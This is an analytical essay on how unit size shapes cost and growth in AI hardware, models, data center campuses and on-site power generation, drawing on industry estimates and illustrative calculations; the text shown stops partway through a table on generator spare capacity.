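A small chip is less likely to contain a defect, and the maker throws away less silicon when it does. In an invented example, one large chip costs $370, while eight small chips with the same total area cost about $148, or 60 percent less. Most of the saving comes from the higher share of chips that work, which is 90 percent for the small chips and 45 percent for the large one. The rest comes from fitting more small chips near the edge of a round wafer. The example exaggerates the benefit because makers can often sell a large chip with its faulty sections switched off.

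Joining the eight pieces adds costs. If each piece has a 1 percent chance of failing during assembly and one failure ruins the package, the cost of the silicon rises to about $160 per working package. The connections also take up space and use energy, and the packaging needs its own production line.

Chiplets can also bring the benefits of modularity. A designer can replace one chiplet and keep the others, or use an expensive process only for the parts that benefit from it. But cutting a tightly connected design into pieces makes the pieces cheaper to produce without making them independent, so in the model of McNerney and colleagues it wouldn't speed up long-run improvement.

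Chiplets make the manufactured parts smaller, but the customer still buys one large accelerator. The measured unit size of an accelerator could therefore keep growing while its makers benefit from smaller parts.

### Where large factories still limit supply

As fabs grew more expensive, fewer companies could build them. In Irwin and Klenow's data, an average of 18 firms made each generation of DRAM. ASML refers to "all three major DRAM players" in its annual report. TechSoda reports that TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the advanced logic chips in AI servers. The equipment makers also depend on single suppliers. A post on longform.social quotes ASML's warning that it would be "materially unable to conduct its business" if its only supplier of optics, Carl Zeiss SMT, could not maintain or expand production.

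Solar panels are also made in large factories, but a buyer can usually switch to another factory. A fire, an earthquake or a blockade at TSMC's main sites could stop most production of AI chips, even though each chip is a small, standardized product.

New capacity also takes years to arrive. ASML (2026) reports a backlog of €38.8 billion in machine orders at the end of 2025, about 1.6 times its machine sales for that year. According to ChipPub, EUV machines account for €25.5 billion of the backlog, or more than two years of EUV sales at the 2025 rate. An analyst quoted in LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* says that ASML plans to raise its output of standard EUV machines from about 65 in 2026 to 85 in 2027 and about 110 in 2028, and that the systems are nearly fully booked.

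Memory has been one of the components in shortest supply. heise online's *Lithography systems* describes a "memory crisis" in early 2026 and connects it with ASML's record orders. An accelerator can't run without memory, so a memory shortage can hold back AI even when fabs can make enough accelerators. A shortage of the advanced packaging that joins accelerators to their memory can do the same. Van Gerven reports that TSMC is spending 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 budget on packaging, testing, mask-making and related capacity. That is at least $6 billion.

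Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and CapEx, buoyed by 'multiyear AI megatrend'* (2026) reports that TSMC needs more fabs and tools to meet demand from AI. In Epoch AI's data, spending on accelerators grew about sixteenfold in less than three years, while ASML's planned output of EUV machines grows by about 30 percent a year. The machines last for years, so total capacity accumulates, and better designs get more performance out of each wafer. But accelerator production has probably also grown by taking a larger share of the wafers that fabs already produce, and that share can't rise forever.

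## AI models, chips and gigawatt data centers

Accelerators and copies of a model are granular, while training runs and data center campuses are lumpier, so the theory of unit size makes different predictions for different layers of AI. These predictions are extrapolations from energy technologies.

### From the accelerator to the running copy

The table divides AI into seven layers. Many of the entries are order-of-magnitude estimates.

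| Layer | Cost of one | Number | Time between generations | How it grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Tens of thousands of dollars | Millions a year | About two years | Repetition |
| Rack (a cabinet of linked accelerators) | A few million dollars | Tens of thousands a year | Follows the chips | Mostly repetition |
| Data hall (a building full of racks) | $1 billion to $2 billion with its chips | Hundreds | Follows the chips | Repetition |
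| Campus | Tens of billions of dollars | Around a hundred large ones | One to four years to build | Enlargement, by adding halls |
| Training run, at the frontier | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Very few | Months to a year | Enlargement |
| Trained model | Almost nothing to copy | Thousands on sale | A few months | Replacement by a new model |
| Running copy | The use of one or more accelerators | Potentially hundreds of millions | Follows the models | Repetition |

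Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each and reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia sells a rack that links 72 accelerators. At $30,000 each, those 72 chips would cost about $2.2 million, and 800,000 chips would fill about 11,000 racks of that size.

The estimate for a hall comes from two sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus in Tennessee had $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 MW in March 2025, or about $23 million of hardware per megawatt. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that the first seven buildings of the campus Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, draw about 525 MW. That is 75 MW per building, enough for about $1.75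 billion of hardware at Colossus's ratio.

"Campus" is the most loosely defined of these units. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 km, even if no network connects them.

### One training run, many copies

During training, thousands of accelerator chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, so the developer needs all of them at once. A developer with a tenth of the chips must train for about ten times as long or do a smaller run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data and estimates the cost of the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023.

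That figure includes only the share of the hardware's cost for the time a run uses it. If the owner of a $7 billion cluster wrote it off over four years and gave one run the whole cluster for three months, the run's share would be about $440 million. Someone would still have had to buy all $7 billion of hardware before the run could start.

However, less is lost when a training run goes wrong than when a reactor project does. The developer saves the model at intervals, so an interrupted run can resume, and a half-trained model often works to some extent. The chips can also be used for other work when the run ends.

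Copying the finished model costs very little, but running it requires expensive chips. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model is a one-terabyte file. Storing another copy costs less than $100, but the copy must be in the accelerators' fast memory to answer questions. If each accelerator has 200 gigabytes of memory and costs $30,000, the model needs five to hold the file and a sixth for working space, for a total of $180,000. This group can serve many users at once, but when it is full, serving another user requires more hardware.

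A developer can spread the cost of training a model over every later use, but it pays the cost of running the model each time. Because of this difference, the philosopher Toby Ord expects running costs to be a persistent burden as developers rely more on letting models compute for longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, so the burden may not last.

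Developers can also reduce the compute needed to run each copy of a model by using more compute in training. They can train a small model on far more data than usual (overtraining) or on the outputs of a larger model (distillation). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting running compute tenfold takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute.

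Spending more on training to make a model cheaper to run is worthwhile only if people use the model enough. Suppose a model costs $10 million to train and $1 per thousand answers to run. A version that costs $100 million to train and 10 cents per thousand answers to run pays for itself after 100 billion answers. If that version cost $1 billion to train, it would take 1.1 trillion answers. Copies that are cheap to run therefore depend partly on large training runs, much as cheap chips depend on large fabs.

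### The price of a fixed capability

Companies usually charge for the use of AI models by the token, a short piece of text. If small, repeatable units get cheaper quickly, the price of using a model should fall fast. It has, but researchers' estimates of how fast vary widely, and they differ in what they count and how they hold quality constant.

Epoch AI tracked the price per token needed to reach a fixed score on standard tests. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other performance levels, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, and the fastest drops came in the most recent year of data.

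Price per token can mislead because newer models often reason at length before they answer. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a model uses five times as many tokens, the task costs half as much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the cost of running whole benchmarks and finds that the price of a given score fell about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. A newer Epoch AI analysis, which also accounts for how many tokens a model needs, reports a 13-fold fall each year.

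Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a much slower decline. Zhu fitted a price index to models across the whole market instead of following the cheapest model that reaches a certain score. The index uses a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 59 percent.

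| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per token | Cheapest model with a given score | 2023 to 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Epoch AI, per task | Cheapest way to reach a given performance | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, per benchmark run | Models with the best combinations of price and score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
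| Zhu, per token | Listed prices across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu, per task | Listed prices across the market | Parts of April 2025 to July 2026 | No decline established |

Much of the gap arises because the best available deal gets cheaper faster than the market as a whole. A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months benefits from the rapid price decline. But many models stay on sale long after a cheaper one can match them, which keeps the market-wide index up. Zhu's estimate weights every listing equally, regardless of sales. In a check on 56 models in 2025, weighting by use made the decline steeper, from about 7-fold to about 22-fold a year. The check covered only those models and used a different version of the index, but it suggests that buyers moved toward the better deals.

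The evidence on completed tasks is weaker than the evidence on tokens. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper because the data didn't establish it. The result relied on token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in Epoch AI's per-task data, so it can't contradict the 13-fold estimate. For software engineering, Gundlach and colleagues had 13 data points and can't rule out that the price didn't fall at all.

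All the established estimates are well above the 12 percent a year at which solar modules got cheaper. However, repetition doesn't explain most of the decline. If it did, a model would get cheaper as its developer ran more copies of it. Zhu found that the listed prices of existing models fell by only about 7 percent a year, and that the whole decline at constant capability came from new and better models. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the index. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

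This pattern fits two other explanations for fast improvement: quick replacement of designs and cheap experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made capability about three times cheaper each year. On science questions, prices on the price-performance frontier fell 5.3-fold a year overall and 4.6-fold for open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Competition holds down the profit on those models, so their prices are a better guide to technical progress. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves 3.2 for algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, hardware therefore explains only about a fifth of the overall decline, and a theory about chip size explains little of the rest.

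Copies of a model are easy to replicate, but the newest models are becoming more expensive to run, even as older capabilities get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because developers made models larger and had them reason for longer. On the science questions, about half of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending.

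### Adoption by individuals and by firms

Cheaper units spread faster in Wilson and colleagues' adoption data. Access to an AI model costs very little, because a buyer can start with one account and doesn't have to own an accelerator. But Greene and colleagues found no relationship between unit size and adoption speed among technologies adopted mainly by firms, so a low price is a much weaker reason to expect rapid adoption at work.

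Firms also have work to do beyond opening an account. An employee can ask a chatbot for help with a letter and judge the answer alone, but a company that wants a model to handle invoices must give it access to records, change its procedures and decide who checks the results. This customization tends to slow both learning and adoption. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. One organization's tasks aren't representative, but the result illustrates why a firm might buy access quickly and reorganize its work slowly.

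Spending on compute shows that demand is growing fast, but not how much of it comes from individuals and how much from firms. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures include the cost of developing models. Epoch AI also calculates that planned data centers could run more AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) than the United States has workers, and asks whether there will be enough work for them. The number of running agents can grow much faster than firms find uses for them.

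### The growth of the largest sites

The theory seems to fit whole data center sites less well. It predicts that large units develop slowly, but the computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. Each year, their power needs doubled and their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold.

Adding more chips and improving each chip contributed about equally to the growth in leading systems' performance. The number of chips in a leading system grew 1.6-fold a year, from 27,648 in the largest system in 2019 to 200,000 in Colossus, and the performance of each chip also grew 1.6-fold a year. Dividing the growth in hardware cost by the growth in chip numbers implies that cost per chip rose by about 19 percent a year, but performance per dollar still improved by about 32 percent a year.

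Growth has since sped up. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3-fold a year). The record for power has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold a year), according to its *AI data centers*. These rates aren't strictly comparable with those of Pilz and colleagues, who measured performance at a different numerical precision.

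Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites as of November 2026, counting only the power available to computing equipment.

| Site | Power for computing |
|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 MW |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW |
| Largest planned: Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft), 2028 | 2,263 MW |

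Epoch AI infers many of these figures from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, and about 80 percent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The order of the top three sites is therefore uncertain, and it also depends on the measure. Colossus 2 is the largest by computing capacity, which Epoch AI (2026) estimates is equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

These sites take much less time to build than reactors. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites in Epoch AI's database. A Chinese reactor typically takes five to six years.

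These times are imperfect evidence. Epoch AI counts from when it can see land being cleared or finds a permit, so the times exclude the earlier search for land and power. By default, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, and it sets a later date if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Some of the later milestones are projections. The database includes planned sites only once construction has started and completion looks likely, so it omits projects that fail early.

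### Huge sites built from repeated halls

The theory concerns how fast a technology gets cheaper and spreads, so rapid growth in size doesn't by itself contradict it. Companies can build bigger sites simply by spending more, and hardware costs did grow 1.9-fold a year, but that growth can't continue forever. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending at five of the largest American technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. In a later study of Anthropic, it concluded that financing was still unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

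The short construction times are harder to reconcile with a view of the campus as one lumpy unit. Where's Your Ed At's *Where Are All the Data Centers*, a skeptical article about the boom, cites a 1 MW data center in Raleigh, North Carolina, that took eleven months to build, to show that even small ones are hard to build. But if a 1,000 MW site takes about two years, it has a thousand times the capacity and takes only about twice as long. Builders could hardly achieve that with a single structure a thousand times as large, but they can by having many crews put up similar halls at the same time.

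Individual sites support this explanation. In Epoch AI's data, Abilene had computing capacity equivalent to about 130,000 H100s in September 2025, 250,000 in December and 510,000 the following May. The owner could use each part while builders worked on the next. At New Carlisle, Amazon plans 23 more buildings after the first seven, for a total of 2.2 GW, or again about 75 MW each. If demand disappeared halfway through construction, the company would still have working buildings, which would be worth far more than a half-built reactor.

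The halls on a campus, however, share land, permits, network connections and power equipment, so a late substation can leave all of them idle. *Where Are All the Data Centers* also describes a finished building with hardly any equipment inside. Builders can put up more shells quickly, but a shell can't do any computing until it has chips and power.

How lumpy a campus is also depends on what its owner does with it. For a company running copies of a model, the campus can be granular, because each hall can serve users without the others. It can be lumpy for a company using the whole campus for one training run, because the halls have to work together and half of them would take longer to do the same run. Epoch AI points out that a data center may run many workloads at once instead of one training run.

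Repetition should also make data halls cheaper to build, but there is little public evidence on whether it has. The best test would compare the cost per megawatt of the first hall on a campus with that of the tenth, excluding the cost of chips.

### When chips get cheaper and buildings don't

When parts of a product improve at different rates, the slowest become a bottleneck for the whole product. In a hypothetical example, chips initially make up 60 percent of the cost of a unit of computing and get 30 percent cheaper every year, while the cost of everything else, such as buildings, cooling and electricity, stays the same.

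| Year | Chips | Everything else | Total | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0 | 40.0 | 100.0 | |
| 1 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 82.0 | 18% |
| 2 | 29.4 | 40.0 | 69.4 | 15% |
| 3 | 20.6 | 40.0 | 60.6 | 13% |
| 4 | 14.4 | 40.0 | 54.4 | 10% |
| 5 | 10.1 | 40.0 | 50.1 | 8% |

The total cost falls by 18 percent in the first year but only 8 percent in the fifth, although chip costs fall by 30 percent every year. Each year's fall in the total is 30 percent multiplied by chips' share of the cost at the start of that year, and that share drops from 60 percent to about 26 percent by the start of the fifth year. The total can never fall below 40 percent of its starting level, however cheap chips become.

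A forecast that extended the first year's 18 percent decline would give a total of 37 after five years instead of 50. The error would keep growing, because the forecast would treat a decline in one part as a decline in the whole.

The assumption that the cost of everything else per unit of computing stays flat may be too pessimistic. The cost of buildings and power supplies is roughly proportional to their capacity in megawatts, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year. If the cost per megawatt stayed constant, "everything else" would get about 25 percent cheaper per unit of computing each year, and the total cost per unit would fall by about 28 percent in both the first year and the fifth. The bottleneck in the table appears only if the cost per megawatt rises by 34 percent a year, cancelling the efficiency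 gain. A smaller increase would produce a milder slowdown.

The cost of buildings can therefore hold back AI less than the table suggests, as long as chips keep becoming more efficient. Efficiency doesn't offset delays in the same way, because even an efficient chip can't run in a data center without power.

### Moving toward smaller units

Builders can make the physical side of AI more granular by moving work from the site to a factory. Eusterman (2026), in *How Giga builds AI-ready data centers in 9 months*, claims that Giga can deliver a data center in less than half the usual time because it makes much of the equipment itself. This is the vendor's description of its own product, not an independent measurement. Factory-made modules saved little labor at the Vogtle nuclear plant, which is a reason for caution. Data halls should be easier to build from modules, because racks and cooling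 units are more standardized and a fault in one rarely affects the whole building.

Training across several sites would reduce how large any one campus has to be. Pilz and colleagues project that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 GW of power. They think companies could probably get the chips and the money, but that power will be the main constraint. Spreading a training run over ten sites would cut the need to 900 MW each, though each site would still be about as large as the biggest ones operating today.

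The main difficulty in training a model across several sites is communication between them. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many steps. In the simplest method, each site works on different data and then sends its proposed adjustments to the others before the next step begins.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a trillion parameters and each site sends two bytes per parameter at each training step. That is 16 trillion bits, which take 16 seconds over a link that carries a trillion bits a second. If the computing for each step takes 10 seconds, the chips spend about 62 percent of their time waiting. If the sites exchange adjustments only once every hundred steps, the waiting falls to less than 2 percent. But their versions of the model drift apart between exchanges, so training may improve the model less for the same amount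 of computing.

Chips within a site exchange data far more often than chips at different sites, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip and each chip needs results from others to finish a calculation. Developers can therefore divide a training run between a few big sites much more easily than among thousands of small ones. Running copies of a trained model is much easier to spread out, since each copy needs fast connections only among its own chips.

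Models can also be small. Epoch AI reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip lag the frontier by a year or less. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, open-weight models provide much of the best value at low and medium cost, while the highest scores mostly come from closed models.

There seems to be a limit to how far a model can usefully be divided. A "mixture of experts" model has many parts, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token, which saves computation. Gundlach and colleagues found that these models did well at moderate and high cost, but ordinary models were more economical at the lowest cost. They suggest that each expert needs a minimum size, and that choosing between experts and passing data among them adds overhead that outweighs the savings in small systems. Mixture-of-experts models also tend to be newer, so their design may not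 be the only reason they perform well.

### Whether AI still needs large single runs

Developers are still paying for ever larger training runs, though they might stop if small models could match large ones. According to Epoch AI, which attributes most of AI's progress to scale, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year. The periods differ, but longer training runs must explain part of the gap, and runs can't keep getting longer because they would eventually finish too late to be useful.

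The success of small models is weaker evidence against the need for large training runs than it looks. When a small model catches up after a year, its developer may have trained it on a large model's outputs or copied methods that others discovered with large runs. In either case, small models spread a capability cheaply after someone else has paid to create it. Much better evidence would be a developer matching the frontier with only small runs and no outputs from larger models.

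Developers can also improve performance by letting a model reason for longer, which raises the cost of each use but doesn't require a larger training run. The link between spending and scores on science questions suggests that longer reasoning has been important there. But on the mathematics and software benchmarks, Gundlach and colleagues found that frontier progress was only 12 to 14 percent faster than cost-adjusted progress. They suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success, improved those scores without directly making the models more expensive to run.

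Reinforcement learning may also suit scattered hardware better than earlier kinds of training. Much of the work is running copies of the model on practice problems, and copies working on different problems don't need to exchange data at every step, though a central system still has to gather the results and update the model. If this kind of training keeps growing, developers could do more of it in separate halls, and the size of their largest cluster would become a poorer measure of how much training they can do.

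## On-site power for AI data centers

In much of the United States, developers can now build a data center faster than the local utility can connect it to the grid. Many have therefore started building their own power plants on site, an arrangement the industry calls "behind-the-meter" power. Their choices are a useful test of the unit-size theory because the same buyers can get the same product, electricity, from units ranging from a 400 W solar panel to a 400 MW gas turbine.

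### Queues for the grid and for turbines

Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis for the data company Cleanview, reports waits of up to seven years for a grid connection in northern Virginia. One Ohio utility signed no new data center agreements between March 2023 and July 2025. Utilities can't add supply quickly because new power plants wait five years or more for their own connections, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*.

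In Texas, requests to connect large users grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 474 GW in August 2026. The August figure is more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90 percent of it comes from data centers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). Developers will never build most of these projects, because many file requests with several utilities at once, but the speculative requests still slow down the serious ones. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that the Ohio utility had 35 GW of requests in mid-2024, and that 68 percent of them came from developers who did not control any land.

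On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas regulators to audit new data centers and to stop connecting them to the grid until the audit was complete. The pause excluded data centers that generate their own power and don't need the grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). It also excluded projects under construction with approval to connect, and parts of Texas outside the main grid, which ERCOT operates. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) says only that self-powered sites may be exempt. The treatment of approved sites is also unclear, because ERCOT said it would not let data centers start drawing power until it had verified them, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*.

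ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December. It also postponed its first joint study of large requests, which was not expected to produce a transmission plan until fall 2027, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). These delays gave on-site power an advantage in Texas unrelated to engineering.

Developers who want to build an efficient gas plant also have to wait for turbines. Utilities usually buy a combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in a large turbine and uses the exhaust heat to drive a second, steam-powered one. In December 2026 GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the large turbines, was selling delivery slots for 2030 to 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. The plant then takes about two more years to build.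 Turbine makers have been slow to expand because sales fell sharply after earlier booms. Pandey and colleagues note that GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001 but less than 10 GW a year at its low point between 2017 and 2022.

Waiting for power is very expensive for AI data centers. In 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing capacity, or $11.6 million per megawatt per year. A power plant for an off-grid site with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). At Microsoft's price, the site would bring in that much revenue in about five months. Most of the revenue has to pay for chips, but a developer who can start two years earlier can afford an inefficient plant.

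### Planned and running plants

Most of the on-site power planned for AI data centers is not yet running. Thomas used permits, company filings and satellite images to identify 59 American data centers with plans to generate about 90 GW of their own power. In mid-2026 only about 2 GW was running, at four sites, and xAI's Colossus 1 and 2 near Memphis accounted for three quarters of it. Another 1 GW was under construction. Developers had permits for another 36 percent of the total, and the remaining 60 percent had only been announced or was in early planning.

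A permit isn't strong evidence that a plant will be built. Holbrook and colleagues found that a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas got its air permit in less than four weeks for a $900 fee. The permit showed that the equipment fit a standard category, but not that the project had a customer, financing or fuel.

Total running capacity should reach about 3 GW by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The top of that range assumes every project with a signed tenant finishes on time.

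Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for AI sites, but Enverus, an energy data company, expects data centers and other new industrial sites to need only 31.6 GW of on-site generation between 2026 and 2030. Some of the orders may be for delivery after 2030. Others may never reach a working site, as Holbrook and colleagues describe buyers who put down deposits on turbines without having a data center to power.

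Nearly all of this capacity runs on natural gas. An earlier edition of Thomas's analysis found that "virtually none" of the developers planned to build renewables in the short term (cited in International District Energy Association, February 2026).

### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and solar

The table compares the five main options. Small reactors aren't among them because no factory mass-produces them yet.

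| Option | Size of one unit | Order to operation | Yearly output | Data center example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle plant | Turbines of about 400 MW | Up to 80 months | GE Vernova: 30 GW planned for 2030, all gas equipment | Google, Wyoming: over 1 GW planned |
| Small turbines | 5 to 60 MW | 18 to 24 months | Solar Turbines: 0.6 GW average, 2020 to 2024 | xAI, Colossus 1 and 2: 1,498 MW running |
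| Gas engines | 0.5 to 20 MW | 18 to 24 months | INNIO: 3.5 GW in 2025 | OpenAI, Shackelford County, Texas: 2,580 MW contracted |
| Fuel cells | 0.325 MW | 18 to 24 months | Bloom Energy: 1 GW | Oracle and OpenAI, New Mexico: up to 2,450 MW contracted |
| Solar with batteries | Panels of a few hundred watts | About two years, by one estimate | Hundreds of GW of panels worldwide | Crusoe, Nevada: 12 MW of solar running |

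Small turbines are either jet engines adapted for use on the ground or simpler machines designed for industry. Gas engines work like car engines but are much bigger. A fuel cell makes electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

The times for the gas options come from Enverus and describe typical projects, so a particular buyer may wait longer. Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary, plans to raise its output 2.5-fold between 2024 and 2030. INNIO plans to make around 10 GW of engines a year by 2030, and Bloom planned to double its output by the end of 2026.

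The next table gives approximate costs. The figures for the combined-cycle plant and solar are estimates for Texas by S&P Global (2026). The other costs per megawatt-hour are illustrative calculations based on the capital costs reported by Pandey and colleagues. These calculations assume that gas costs $4 per million BTU, the plant runs at 80 percent of capacity, and the owner recovers the investment over 15 years at 8 percent. They leave out the cost of maintenance and spare units.

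| Option | Capital cost per kW | Efficiency | Cost per MWh | CO₂ per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle plant | Included in cost per MWh | Over 60% | $61 | 300 kg |
| Small turbines | $1,500 to $2,000 | 33% to 40% | about $67 | 500 kg |
| Gas engines | $1,700 to $2,000 | about 40% | about $65 | 450 kg |
| Fuel cells | $3,000 to $4,000 | 49% to 57% | about $84 | 350 kg |
| Solar with batteries | Included in cost per MWh | No fuel | $130 | None in operation |

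The efficiency figure for small turbines is based on Pandey and colleagues' statement that combined-cycle plants are 50 to 80 percent more efficient than turbines alone. The figure for engines is based on how much gas Holbrook and colleagues say one site needs to generate 750 MW.

Leaving out maintenance makes the small units look cheaper than they are, especially fuel cells, because Bloom's customers have to replace the cells every five or six years. Even so, the extra fuel that small turbines burn is a minor expense for a data center. At these figures, a small turbine burns about $15 more gas per megawatt-hour than a combined-cycle plant. That comes to about $130 million a year for a site that draws 1 GW continuously, or roughly 1 percent of its revenue at Microsoft's price.

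### Falling costs or fast delivery

Solar panels and batteries fit the unit-size theory well. According to Woodwell Climate's *Crucial industries could be uncompetitive without renewable power* (2026), solar prices fell by 14 percent a year over the past decade and battery prices by 20 percent. The battery decline implies a learning rate of 20 percent if production doubled every year, or 36 percent if it doubled every two years. Sweerts and colleagues reported a measured rate between the two, 30 percent, for the lithium-ion batteries used in electronics.

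Bloom builds each 325 kW fuel cell generator from stacks of about 1 kW, so it makes roughly a million stacks a year. That is far more units than any turbine maker produces, yet fuel cells cost about twice as much per kilowatt as gas engines. Sweerts and colleagues' average learning rate of 14 percent for storage technologies includes fuel cells, but rates within the group varied too much for the average to be a good estimate of Bloom's. If Bloom's learning rate were 20 percent, its cumulative production would have to double about three times for its fuel cells to match the price of gas engines.

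Small turbines and engines aren't getting cheaper. Pandey and colleagues found that costs were rising for every kind of generator. Oil industry suppliers have moved their equipment to data centers, and an analyst quoted by S&P Global said of the business model, "You just sell the equipment at higher prices."

Prices during a shortage are a poor guide to production costs, however. GE Vernova's new gas contracts cost 10 to 20 percent more than those at the end of 2025. dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* reports that the company's operating margin rose from 8.1 to 15.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, so at least part of the price increase is probably profit. Production costs may still fall when supply catches up. They are unlikely to fall as fast as solar's did, because manufacturers have made turbines and engines for decades and need very large orders to double their cumulative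 production.

The main attraction of on-site engines is that they arrive early and in steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer needs 1,000 MW. A large plant would deliver all of it in month 48. Engines would arrive at 50 MW a month from month 18 and reach the full 1,000 MW in month 37. By month 48, the engines would have supplied about 1,700 megawatt-years, worth about $17 billion in revenue at $10 million per megawatt-year. If the developer couldn't use any engines until the last one arrived, they would have supplied only about 920 megawatt-years, worth about $9 billion. In this example, finishing earlier and arriving in steps contribute about equally to the engines' extra revenue.

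Delivery in steps is worth less to a developer that doesn't have chips ready or needs the whole campus for one training run.

Small size speeds up installation more reliably than it shortens the wait for delivery. GE Vernova says its 35 MW truck-mounted turbine takes 14 days to install, but Pandey and colleagues put the wait for small turbines at one to three years. Holbrook and colleagues report that by September 2026, turbine makers had no open slots until after 2030. One reason is that only four Western companies make the blades, which need exotic alloys and extremely precise machining.

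Engines need fewer special materials, and many firms already made similar ones as diesel backup generators. Holbrook and colleagues counted 12 manufacturers with large off-grid data center orders in 2025 and 22 a year later. Small units may therefore help buyers most by letting more suppliers into the market. Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus for OpenAI, ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. Crusoe also plans to use engines from old Boeing 747s at another site.

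Small units can also be portable. xAI rented truck-mounted generators for Colossus 1 and started its first chips about four months after site work began. A developer can move such generators to another site or keep them as backup once the grid connection arrives.

Running many machines creates extra maintenance work. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a site with 500 engines, each needing minor servicing every 2,000 hours, would require about 40 services a week.

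### Spare capacity

A data center on the grid can draw on thousands of power plants, so the failure of one has little effect. An off-grid site needs its own spare capacity, and it needs fewer megawatts of it if its generating units are small.

Suppose a site needs 100 MW with a probability of at least 99.9 percent. These are invented figures, in which each generator is available 95 percent of the time and generators fail independently. If n is the number of generators and k is the number needed to supply 100 MW, the probability of having enough power is

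P = Σ C(n, i) · 0.95^i · 0.05^(n−i), summed from i = k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i working generators out of n. With four 50 MW generators, the site falls short only if three or four of them are out of service at once:

4 · 0.95 · 0.05³ + 0.05⁴ = 0.0005, or 0.05 percent

Three generators would fall short 0.7 percent of the time, which is too often. The table lists several unit sizes and the fewest generators of each size that meet the target.

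| Unit size | Units needed | Total capacity | Probability of having 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 3 | 300 MW | 99.99% |
| 50 MW | 4 | 200 MW | 99.95% |
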